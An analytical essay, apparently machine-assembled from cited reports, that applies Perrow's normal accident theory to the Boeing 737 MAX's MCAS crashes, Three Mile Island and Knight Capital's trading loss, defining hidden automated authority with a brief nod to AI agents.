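# Hidden automation as interactive complexity or tight coupling: MCAS and AI agents

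## Perrow's theory and the three flights on which MCAS misfired

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) to explain why some technologies keep having catastrophes that better training and stricter procedures do not prevent. He traced these catastrophes to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the degree to which the system's parts can affect each other in ways that are unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible to the people running it. Tight coupling is a lack of slack (spare time, spare capacity or alternative routes) between steps, so that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in.

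The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, is a function in the flight-control computers of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. It could push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots, and their manuals did not mention it. On three flights in 2018 and 2019, a false reading from one sensor triggered it. One flight landed, and the other two crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS could be an example of either interactive complexity or tight coupling. The pilots met an interaction that nobody had described to them, which suggests complexity, and they had little time to undo it, which suggests tight coupling. The same uncertainty applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal, with some freedom to choose the steps.

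### Three Mile Island and the system accident

Perrow started from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Piccard's 2011 review of *Normal Accidents*, written for a university course, describes Perrow's reconstruction of the accident in detail.

The reactor had two loops of water. The primary loop ran through the core, and the secondary loop carried the heat to the turbines. Perhaps a cup of water leaked through seals in the equipment that cleaned the secondary water, and this probably produced a false signal that stopped two pumps. The secondary loop no longer removed heat, so emergency pumps started. But maintenance workers had closed the valves on those pumps' lines two days earlier, so no water got through. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed, and the operators took eight minutes to notice.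 Meanwhile the reactor shut itself down, but the core kept giving off heat, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was closed. It stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of what the core held.

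All of these failures happened within the first thirteen seconds. The operators then made things worse by following their procedures. They cut back the emergency water because they thought, from a gauge reading, that a surge tank was about to fill, which is a recognised danger in such plants. Thirty-three hours into the accident, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded inside the containment building. The explosion produced about half the pressure the building could withstand.

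No single failure in this list was remarkable, and most had a backup. Perrow opens the book with an everyday example of the same pattern. A coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked indoors, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, a strike has stopped the buses, and somebody misses a job interview. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way the parts of the morning were connected, rather than to any one failure.

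From this Perrow draws the distinction that the rest of his theory depends on. In a component failure accident, one or more failures follow one another along an expected path. A system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both kinds begin with some part breaking. They differ in whether the people who designed and ran the system had foreseen how the failures would combine, not in the number of broken parts or the size of the disaster.

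The accident at the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit is a borderline case for Perrow's test. A piece of zirconium sheet metal tore loose, drifted and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core overheated and melted. The sheet was a safety device, added at the insistence of a safety committee, and it did not appear on the blueprints. Perrow still classifies the accident as a component failure. He uses it to illustrate how complex and tightly coupled reactors are, but he treats the melting itself as one failure leading to the next.

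Perrow divides a system into parts, units (groups of parts that do a job together), subsystems and the whole. He calls damage an incident if it stays within a part or a unit, and an accident only if it reaches a subsystem or the whole. He leaves out of this scheme what he calls final accidents, such as a wing breaking off in flight, because the operator can do nothing to influence them.

Perrow calls an accident normal if the system's own characteristics will inevitably produce it, even if it happens rarely. A short commentary, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, objects to this wording because complexity and coupling are states, and a state does not produce an event such as an accident unless something else happens too. The commentary treats this as a slip of expression and still considers Perrow's work required reading. The correction is useful here because each of the MCAS flights had a definite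 triggering event, and the theory is about how the system then responded to it.

### The grid of industries

Perrow charts systems on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from linear interactions, which are expected or at least visible, to complex ones, and the vertical axis runs from loose to tight coupling. Nuclear power plants are near the corner where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. Dams are as tightly coupled, but their interactions are linear. Research and development firms have complex interactions but loose coupling, and the post office has mostly linear interactions and loose coupling. Airways and junior colleges are near the middle.

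The axes are independent, so an industry can be high on one and low on the other. Systems that are high on both are dangerous because they place conflicting demands on an organisation. Operators need the freedom to think and act for themselves because nobody can predict the interactions, but somebody at the centre needs to fix the responses in advance because trouble spreads fast. Piccard summarises Perrow's conclusion as saying that no organisation can meet both demands, so one should expect every nuclear plant to be badly run. Complexity and tight coupling can also have benefits, so they are not simply mistakes that a better designer would have avoided. For example, using the waste heat of one subsystem to warm another saves fuel, but it also means that one broken heat exchanger disturbs both. Perrow calls this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several functions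 at once because they share a part.

Perrow puts aircraft in the complex and tightly coupled quadrant of his chart, together with nuclear plants, chemical plants and space missions. He puts the airways, meaning the network of routes and air traffic control, near the centre, and mentions air traffic control as an example of a system that people redesigned to be more linear.

However, a system's position on Perrow's chart does not determine what kind of accident it has in any particular case. American nuclear plants, for example, filed roughly 3,000 reports of abnormal events a year. Perrow estimated that about 90% of these were incidents and 10% were accidents, and that perhaps 5% to 10% of the accidents were system accidents. That comes to between 15 and 30 system accidents a year in the industry he considered the worst placed on the chart.

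### What the stabilizer does and what MCAS was for

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail of an aircraft. On the 737, an electric motor tilts the whole stabilizer, while the control column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels along the stabilizer's rear edge. Pilots use the column for brief corrections and the stabilizer for lasting ones. Trimming means setting the stabilizer so that, at the aircraft's current speed and loading, the pilot can hold the flight path with no force on the column. Mistrim is the distance between the stabilizer's actual position and that force-free position. If an aircraft has a large nose-down mistrim, a pilot must keep pulling on the column to fly level.

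The cockpit shows the stabilizer's position on a scale from 0 units, full nose down, to 17, full nose up, with 4 as neutral, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The stabilizer was set to 5.6 and 6.6 units before the two fatal take-offs. Pilots normally trim with electric switches on the control wheel, but they can also turn a wheel by hand. Two cutout switches on the stand between the seats disconnect the motor, which disables both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim and leaves only the hand wheel.

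The 737 MAX was a new version of the older 737 Next Generation, with engines that had a larger fan and a redesigned housing. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), draws on a review of Boeing's certification documents after the crashes. It reports that during early design Boeing found that the new engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack and a medium speed. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and beyond a certain value the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. To counteract the nose-up tendency, Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS as an extension of an existing function called speed trim. Later in development, it extended MCAS to low speeds.

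As first delivered, MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) were fully in, and the angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed. The 737 MAX measures that angle with two vanes, one on each side of the nose, and a high reading from either one was enough to meet the angle condition. MCAS then tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, and moved it back when the angle fell below the threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high, MCAS started again 5 seconds later. If a false reading stayed high, MCAS never moved the stabilizer back, and it kept restarting 5 seconds after the pilots used the switches for as long as the conditions lasted.

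Boeing later changed the design on each of these points. Both sensors must now agree, MCAS activates only once in response to a false reading, and its movement is limited so that pilots can override it by pulling on the column.

The computers also used the angle-of-attack reading to calculate airspeed and altitude and to activate the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of an approaching stall. The NTSB therefore found the same symptoms on the captain's side on all three flights: the stick shaker went off as the aircraft left the ground, the airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's, and alerts showed that the two sides disagreed (IAS DISAGREE for indicated airspeed, ALT DISAGREE for altitude). None of these alerts was specific to MCAS.

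### 28 October 2018: Denpasar to Jakarta

The aircraft on the first flight was a nearly new 737 MAX 8, registered PK-LQP, of the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On 26 October, on a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado in Indonesia, flags for faulty speed and altitude data appeared on the captain's display. The flags came back on later flights, and on 28 October engineers at Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement sensor was wrong by 21°, and the installation test did not reveal the error. These facts come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT. The preliminary report had put the difference between the left and right angle-of-attack readings at about 20°.

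The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening. The left stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued until landing. The crew also had the two disagreement alerts and a FEEL DIFF PRESS light, which concerns the system that gives the control column its artificial resistance. After the flaps retracted, the stabilizer moved towards nose down by itself for 10 seconds, and the crew countered with the electric trim switches. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

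The captain moved the cutout switches to CUTOUT. When he put them back to NORMAL, the trouble returned almost at once, so he moved them to CUTOUT again and left them there. The pilots went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. They flew the rest of the way to Jakarta trimming with the hand wheel, with the stick shaker still going, and landed.

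The captain told the engineers about the airspeed and altitude alerts and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light, but not about the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. The AOA DISAGREE alert would have pointed to the angle-of-attack sensor, but it was not available on this aircraft. KNKT concluded that only the maintenance tasks for that alert would have fixed the fault.

### 29 October 2018: Lion Air 610

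The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang with a different crew and 189 people on board. The cockpit voice recorder captured the pilots' briefing before departure, which covered an unserviceable direction finder, the taxi route and the weather. The recording includes no discussion of the problems logged the day before.

The left and right angle-of-attack readings differed by about 21° from the take-off run to the end of the recording. The left stick shaker began as the nose wheel came up. In the next forty seconds the first officer called out a take-off configuration warning, then disagreeing airspeeds (164 knots on the left, 173 on the right), then disagreeing altitudes (340 feet against 570). He asked the controller what altitude the radar showed, and later what speed. The captain, who was flying, called for the unreliable-airspeed memory items, which pilots are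 supposed to know by heart, but got no answer.

Just under two minutes after lift-off, the flaps were fully retracted and the automatic trim ran for about 10 seconds, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain had the flaps extended again and trimmed nose up for 5 seconds, while the aircraft lost about 600 feet. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, but automatic nose-down inputs continued, most of them a second or two long, presumably from the older speed trim function. Some two minutes later the flaps began to retract again, and the voice recorder has no conversation about why.

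KNKT's timeline for Lion Air 610 lists 26 automatic nose-down inputs, each lasting 1 to 8 seconds, in under six and a half minutes after the flaps were fully retracted. The captain answered the first 21 with nose-up trim, often for longer than the input itself. His corrections mostly returned the stabilizer to between 4.5 and 6.3 units and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. He told the captain that there was none, then found it on page 10.1 and began to read it aloud. He also handled the calls from the controllers, who knew only of a "flight control problem" and changed the flight's heading seven times in about five minutes. The captain sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabilizer.

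At 23:30:48 UTC the captain asked the first officer to take over the controls. The first officer gave 3 seconds of nose-up trim and said that he had control. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units when the next MCAS input came.

| Automatic nose-down input began (UTC) | Length | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim position given (units) | Pull on his control column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | not given |
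| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 23:31:53 | until the recording stopped | none | not given | not given |

During this minute the captain was on the radio, telling the arrival controller that he could not determine the aircraft's altitude because every instrument gave a different one. He asked the controller to keep the airspace 3,000 feet above and below clear. The first officer told him twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the second time he replied that it was okay. By 23:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and the flight recorder stopped eight seconds later. Everyone on board died. The motor had been driving the stabilizer in both directions until the end, so the cutout switches were still in their normal position.

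KNKT concluded that the many alerts, repeated MCAS activations and distracting radio calls all contributed to the crew's difficulty controlling the aircraft. It also judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that KNKT listed nine contributing factors in its final report because it believed Boeing's part alone would not have caused the accident.

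### 10 March 2019: Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 7 November 2018, between the two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that expanded the runaway stabilizer procedure to cover a false angle-of-attack reading. The directive described effects a crew might notice, including a growing nose-down force from repeated trim inputs, and told pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

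Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi four months later with 157 people on board. The captain, who was flying, was 29 and had just over 8,000 flight hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors agreed during the take-off run, unlike Lion Air's. At 05:38:44 UTC, shortly after lift-off, the left reading dipped to 11.1°, rose to 35.7°, and then jumped to 74.5° in three quarters of a second. The right reading never went above 15.3°. The gap peaked at 59° and had narrowed to about 49° near the end of the flight.

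The left stick shaker started and kept going. A Master Caution light came on with an anti-ice warning, the captain's speed and altitude readings drifted below the first officer's, and his display showed a minimum safe speed higher than his apparent speed. He tried twice to engage the autopilot, but it would not stay on. On the third try it stayed on for 32 seconds. Because it was using the same false minimum speed, it lowered the nose to accelerate. The aircraft began to descend, and the autopilot disconnected by itself.

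Four seconds later the flaps finished retracting, and all the conditions for MCAS to activate were met. The first activation, at 05:40:00, lasted 9 seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain was pulling on the control column with a force of about 90 pounds. He trimmed nose up for about 2 seconds, which brought the stabilizer only to 2.3. The ground-proximity warning "don't sink" had already sounded, and it sounded again when MCAS activated a second time at 05:40:22. This time the captain trimmed nose up for 9 seconds, which interrupted the MCAS input after about 7 seconds. When he stopped trimming, the stabilizer was back at 2.3 units.

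The first officer twice suggested the cutout switches, and the captain said, "yes yes do it". The crew set them to CUTOUT at about 05:40:38, roughly forty seconds after the first MCAS activation. When a third MCAS command came five seconds later, the stabilizer did not move. But the switches had also frozen it more than two units further nose down than it had been when the autopilot disengaged.

The crew then flew for two and a half minutes with the motor disconnected. Holding the nose up took an average pull of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. The engines had been at about 94% since take-off, and the aircraft kept gaining speed. At 05:41:21 it passed 340 knots, the maximum operating speed, and an overspeed warning began and continued to the end. The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said no, asked if he could try it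 manually, and after about nine seconds reported that this was not working either. The crew requested a climb to 14,000 feet and then a course back to the airport. The aircraft had nevertheless climbed to about 6,200 feet above the airfield.

At 05:43:04 the captain said that pulling together was not enough, and then, "Put them up". The voice recorder picked up a click like the sound of the cutout switches being moved back. Two short nose-up inputs on the electric trim followed at 05:43:11, which the investigators took as confirmation that the motor was connected again. A fourth MCAS activation began five seconds after the second input. It lasted about 5 seconds and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. Over three and a half seconds, the pilots' pull weakened from 100 pounds to 78 and the nose dropped from 0.5° above the horizon to 7.8° below it. They then pulled harder, but it made no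 difference. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's report gives the maximum force as 110 pounds in its executive summary and 180 in its detailed history of the flight. The recording ended 23 seconds after the activation, with the aircraft pointing more than 40° down at 500 knots, and all 157 people on board died.

The Ethiopian and American investigators disagreed about how to explain the accident. The Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repetitive and uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments on the draft because the final version had left them out. A month later, the NTSB (2023) added objections to several of the findings and repeated its complaint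 that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance.

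## What makes automated authority hidden

MCAS was hidden in the sense that Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. A pilot can lack knowledge about an automatic function in several ways, and these do not all relate to Perrow's two dimensions, interactive complexity and tight coupling, in the same way.

Automated authority is a machine's power to change the world without a person's prior approval. It is hidden when the person who must answer for its effects does not know at least one of four things: that the function exists, that it is acting now, how much it can do, or how to stop it. A household thermostat has automated authority over the boiler, but its owner normally knows all four.

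The responsible person is often someone other than the operator. Pilots answer for a flight, airlines for how they train pilots, regulators for the designs they approve, and engineers for the parts they sign off. A manufacturer can tell some of these people about a function and not others. Under this definition, a function is hidden if the responsible person does not know about it, whether someone kept it quiet or everyone forgot to mention it.

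### What Boeing withheld, and from whom

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of who knew what. The staff collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted about two dozen interviews. They are plainly hostile to Boeing, but they quote its documents at length and include its defence.

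Boeing's engineers and the FAA knew that MCAS existed, but most pilots did not, for reasons that go back to May 2013. That month, a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe the function. According to an entry in the company's tracking database, every new buzzword added costs for Boeing and the airlines because manuals and training had to change. The entry included a proposal to look into dropping the name MCAS. According to the meeting summary, stressing MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name for internal use and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed to this.

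Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019) reports that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft if the MAX required such training.

The speed trim label was accurate in a narrow sense, since the committee concedes that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system. But the committee quotes an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which thought Boeing should have presented MCAS as something new. MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt to the pilot, not to trim the aircraft. The panel believed that FAA staff who fully understood this would probably have required an issue paper, a document on a feature that needs special attention. The FAA's files on the 737 MAX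 contained 88 issue papers, none of them specifically about MCAS. The label left the function visible to the FAA but made it look like something the agency had already examined.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, two leaders of the 737 MAX program approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only far outside normal flight. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

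Boeing told at least one airline about MCAS. In July 2014, almost two years before the redesign, it gave Southwest a 75-page presentation, and two of the slides described the function as operating near the stall and outside the normal range of flight. The information never reached Southwest's pilots. The pilots' unions at Southwest and American Airlines say their members learned of MCAS only after the Lion Air crash.

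Pilots could see and hear the cockpit trim wheels turn when the stabilizer moved, but speed trim turns the same wheels. KNKT thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. In 2012 Boeing considered a warning light that would have lit up when MCAS failed to activate. Boeing decided to rely on the existing speed trim warning instead. In 2014 an employee summarising a meeting on the subject asked whether it was acceptable to give no warning: "after all, what would the crew do?" The proposed light would not have alerted a crew that MCAS was acting on a false reading, but they would have learned from its label that MCAS existed.

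Even people who had approved MCAS did not fully understand its limits. The original design could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and the 2016 redesign raised this to 2.5 degrees. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA and foreign regulators about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw MCAS operate on test flights. JATR found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to match, and that the documents would not have shown FAA technical staff which signals MCAS used or how far its authority went. Boeing's chief project engineer told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it depended on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Engineers below him did know, and one wrote in June 2016 that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but that he did not think this was a safety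 issue.

Boeing did not hide the cutout switches, and every 737 pilot had learned the runaway stabilizer procedure. But pilots also had a more instinctive way to stop a runaway. On every earlier Boeing airliner, pulling back on the control column was enough, according to Peter Lemme, an engineer who writes the blog Satcom Guru. Boeing overrode this protection for MCAS, so the pilot now had to use the electric trim switches as well. Pilots who did not know about MCAS could not have known about this exception.

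Pilots also did not know how quickly they had to act. In November 2012, two Boeing test pilots responded to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. One of them, helped by good teamwork in the cockpit, dealt with it in about 4 seconds. The other took more than 10 and found the outcome catastrophic, which the FAA defines as a failure expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Boeing repeated this result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone passed it to the FAA, the airlines or the pilots, and the program's two most senior managers said they had not known about it. No rule specifically required Boeing to share it. Still, of the omissions the committee describes, this is the most serious, because Boeing's whole case for not telling pilots about MCAS assumed that they would react in time.

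Lemme nevertheless rejects the idea that Boeing concealed its safety reasoning. He calls the analysis of MCAS "faulty, but openly-declared" because the engineers wrote down their methods and assumptions and signed them. For example, they assumed that a pilot would retrim the aircraft after each false activation, so a second activation would be no worse than the first.

They also made an odd calculation, which Lemme sets out. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as hazardous in a part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can fly) that airliners seldom enter. A hazardous failure may occur at most once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing put the chance of being in that part of the envelope at 1 in 1,000 and divided one number by the other:

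10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

This allowed one malfunction in 10,000 hours. In ordinary flight, where Boeing rated the same malfunction as only major, the limit was ten times stricter. The calculation therefore allowed more frequent malfunctions in the conditions where they would do more damage. JATR thought the figure of 1 in 1,000 was a guide for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation.

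Lemme drew on JATR's findings and KNKT's final report, both published in October 2019. The simulator result fits his view only in part. Boeing disclosed its assumption that pilots would react fast, but did not share the test in which a pilot reacted slowly. A regulator who read the analysis could dispute the assumption, but did not have the best evidence against it.

The AOA DISAGREE alert is the opposite of hidden automation, because the pilots believed in a function that was missing. In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working, a year after Boeing had found that it did not work on most of the MAX fleet. An absent alert has no authority, so it falls outside the definition.

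### The case for silence

Bergstra and Burgess reconstruct the reasoning that could justify leaving pilots uninformed. They use promise theory, which describes a system by what each participant undertakes to do for the others. The wording of the promises is theirs, based on public information. In their version, Boeing promises the FAA that MCAS will operate so that pilots need not know it exists, and therefore need not know how it works. By the same reasoning, pilots need no warning when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, because they do not fly by angle of attack and, if they have never heard of MCAS, the warning would only distract them in a busy cockpit. Boeing's chief executive made a similar argument to Congress in 2019, when he said that the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft and no more.

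It is reasonable to think that pilots don't need to know about every component of an aircraft. In their sequel, *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, Bergstra and Burgess (2020) say it is entirely conceivable that pilots could fly the 737 MAX safely without knowing about MCAS. They hold that the aircraft's behavior is what matters to a pilot, and they leave it to cognitive psychology to determine whether knowing about a particular component helps.

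The argument about the sensor warning is weaker because it is circular. The warning is useless to pilots only because Boeing did not tell them about MCAS, so the argument justifies one omission with another. A sensor warning could also have helped explain the false airspeed and altitude readings and the stick shaker.

The rest of the case depends on a factual claim, that pilots would recognise a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer and go straight to the memorised procedure. *The Skill Assumption*, by van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues, argues that this was the mistake. It uses the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based behaviour, which is automatic, rule-based behaviour, which is a learned routine triggered by a familiar sign, and knowledge-based behaviour, which is slow, deliberate reasoning. A memorised checklist is rule-based, so it works only if the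 pilot recognises the sign almost without thinking. The accident pilots presumably knew the checklist but had never had the chance to learn the sign that should trigger it.

The checklist also described the wrong sign for MCAS, because it applied when uncommanded stabilizer movement "occurs continuously". A traditional runaway usually begins after the pilot trims, and the stabilizer then keeps moving in the same direction. MCAS moved it in bursts, against the pilot's trim, while the crew was also dealing with other warnings. Pilots were also used to uncommanded bursts of several seconds, because speed trim produces them in normal flight.

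This reply requires more than a paragraph in the manual. Van Paassen and colleagues think that pilots can learn to recognise such a pattern only in a simulator, with realistic forces and the other alarms going off. If they are right, written disclosure alone would have helped less than Boeing's critics assume. Bergstra and Burgess think that full information would probably have improved the Lion Air crew's chances. They are much less hopeful about the Ethiopian crew, who might have saved the aircraft by timing their use of the electric trim between activations. They say this would have been a highly laudable achievement that a designer could not expect.

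The crew flying from Denpasar to Jakarta stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed, which is the best evidence for leaving it out of the manuals. But van Paassen and colleagues note that a third pilot was in the observer's seat. Possibly because he was not busy flying, he identified the trim as the main threat and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The two accident crews had no such observer. In October 2019, Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft told Congress that pilots wanted more information and that the company would add it to the manuals.

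### Automation surprises and similar failures

In the 1990s, long before the 737 MAX, Nadine Sarter and David Woods described automation surprises, in which an automatic system does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Hidden authority is one of several causes, since most of these surprises came from functions that the pilots knew about and had trained on. For example, the Ethiopian crew knew about their autopilot but were still surprised when it lowered the nose shortly after take-off.

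Another cause is mode confusion, in which the operator knows the system's modes but is mistaken about which one is active. For example, a pilot might enter a number as an angle of descent while the autopilot is set to treat it as a rate of descent. That pilot can check the possible modes and find the active one. The Lion Air 610 crew could not have done this, because MCAS was not on any list they had.

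Sidney Dekker and David Woods call automation "wrong, strong and silent" when it misreads its situation, has the power to act on the misreading, and gives its operators little indication of this. MCAS fits the description on all three flights. But the phrase describes how a machine behaves while it is acting, not what its operators were told beforehand. A fully documented autopilot can fit it too, and MCAS was hidden even on flights where its sensor was correct.

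Opacity is another separate problem. The users of a large neural network may know that it is there, what it can do and how to switch it off, and still be unable to find out why it produced a particular answer. MCAS, by contrast, had a short activation rule, but most pilots did not know the rule existed.

### A harmless function and a forgotten one

The 737 MAX carried passengers for about seventeen months, starting in May 2017, before its first fatal crash. During that time MCAS was an undisclosed background function that had killed nobody. It met the definition of hidden authority as fully then as it did when a sensor failed and Lion Air 610 crashed, so hidden authority cannot by itself be a measure of danger.

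The danger of hidden authority depends on what the function can do and how easily an uninformed person can undo it. Boeing had earlier fitted a version of MCAS to the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick. If Boeing had put this version into the 737 MAX without disclosing it, its authority would still have been hidden, but a pilot who had never heard of it would have stopped it by instinctively pulling back.

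At the trading firm Knight Capital, automation was hidden without anyone concealing it. The firm's order-routing software still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2012 programmers wrote new code to replace it and reused the flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server on 1 August 2012 and started Power Peg. The firm had moved the counter that used to stop Power Peg when an order was complete, so the server kept trading. In about 45 minutes Knight traded some 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

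Dormant code becomes hidden authority only when something can set it off. Power Peg gained authority when orders began to carry the old flag while one server still had the old code. From then on, the people responsible lacked all four pieces of knowledge. They did not realise that the function could still run. The system sent 97 automatic emails that morning mentioning an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Nobody knew that the function no longer had a stopping point. Staff trying to stop the trading removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg there as well. Power Peg therefore fits the definition, although nobody decided to conceal it.

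### What concealment changes in Perrow's terms

Hiding a function's existence or activation directly increases interactive complexity if it is hidden from the system's operators. Pilots who do not know that a function exists cannot anticipate how it will combine with a faulty sensor. If they cannot tell that it is acting, they cannot trace the aircraft's behaviour to its cause. The staff's ignorance on Knight's trading floor had the same effect, although no one had deceived them.

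How tightly a system is coupled depends on its slack, and most of an aircraft's slack comes from its hardware. MCAS would have moved the stabilizer just as fast if every pilot had read a chapter about it. Hiding the way to stop a function does reduce slack, because people can't use a way out they don't know about. With MCAS, pilots mostly didn't know that pulling back on the control column would not stop it, or about the ten-second result.

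Ignorance of a function's limits is harder to classify as either interactive complexity or tight coupling. The people who didn't know the limits of MCAS included the chief project engineer and FAA staff, who could have insisted on a second sensor or a cap on repeated activations before the aircraft entered service. Their ignorance helps explain how a design with so little slack was approved, but the design would have been just as tightly coupled if they had known the limits and approved it anyway.

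The two crashes, four months apart, allow a rough comparison because MCAS was disclosed between them. The FAA's emergency directive of November 2018 did not name MCAS, but Boeing described the function to the airlines three days later. By the second crash, in March 2019, neither MCAS nor the use of the cutout switches was secret. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 used the switches but still could not bring the stabilizer back by hand.

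## Interactive complexity: did MCAS create unexpected interactions?

Leaving MCAS out of the manuals made the 737 MAX harder for pilots to understand, but interactive complexity requires more than surprise. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) paraphrases Perrow as saying that the events that follow an unexpected interaction are also "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". For some critical period, people must be unable to work out what is happening.

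### Perrow's indicators of complexity

A system can have many parts and still be simple by this definition. Piccard explains that Perrow calls an interaction linear if it is part of normal operation or visible, even if it is unplanned and involves many parts. If a machine on a car assembly line breaks, the next station runs out of work, and everyone can see why. In the commentary *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, interactive complexity refers to the interfaces between parts, so a few simple parts with obscure connections can make a complex system.

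A task can also be very difficult without being complex in this sense. Dulac and colleagues give the example of landing on an aircraft carrier, which they call a naval aviator's hardest task. Many accidents result, but crews know nearly everything technical about the operation, and the risk comes from the difficulty of the landing itself.

Piccard lists six characteristics that Perrow uses to recognise a complex system:

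- Parts are close together although they do not follow one another in the production sequence. For example, one explosion can disable two neighbouring subsystems.
- There are many common-mode connections, where separate functions depend on a shared part.
- There are unfamiliar or unintended feedback loops.
- There are many control parameters that could interact.
- Operators get information indirectly or have to infer it. At Three Mile Island, no instrument directly measured the level of coolant in the reactor.
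- People have a limited understanding of some processes, such as certain chemical reactions, which they know will work without fully knowing why.

These are features of systems, so they can indicate that baffling interactions are likely, but they can't show that a particular accident involved one. A system does not need many complex interactions to be at risk. Perrow roughly estimated that about 90% of interactions are linear even in systems prone to system accidents, compared with 99% in others. One new function in a familiar aircraft could therefore make a difference.

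### One vane, several effects

The argument that MCAS made the 737 MAX interactively complex has four steps:

1. One faulty vane disturbed the stall warning, the airspeed and altitude readings, and MCAS at the same time.
2. The alerts drew the crew's attention to problems other than the stabilizer.
3. The crew lacked the idea that would have connected the alerts to the stabilizer's movement.
4. The people who had to manage the interaction therefore could not understand it while it was happening.

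The shared cause is the best established of these claims because it appears in the flight data the NTSB reviewed for all three flights. Lemme, on Satcom Guru, adds a clear example of a common-mode connection. When the stall warning is active, another feature makes the control column much heavier to pull, and no light or alarm alerted the pilots to this effect. They therefore had to pull against the added resistance while MCAS was pushing the nose down.

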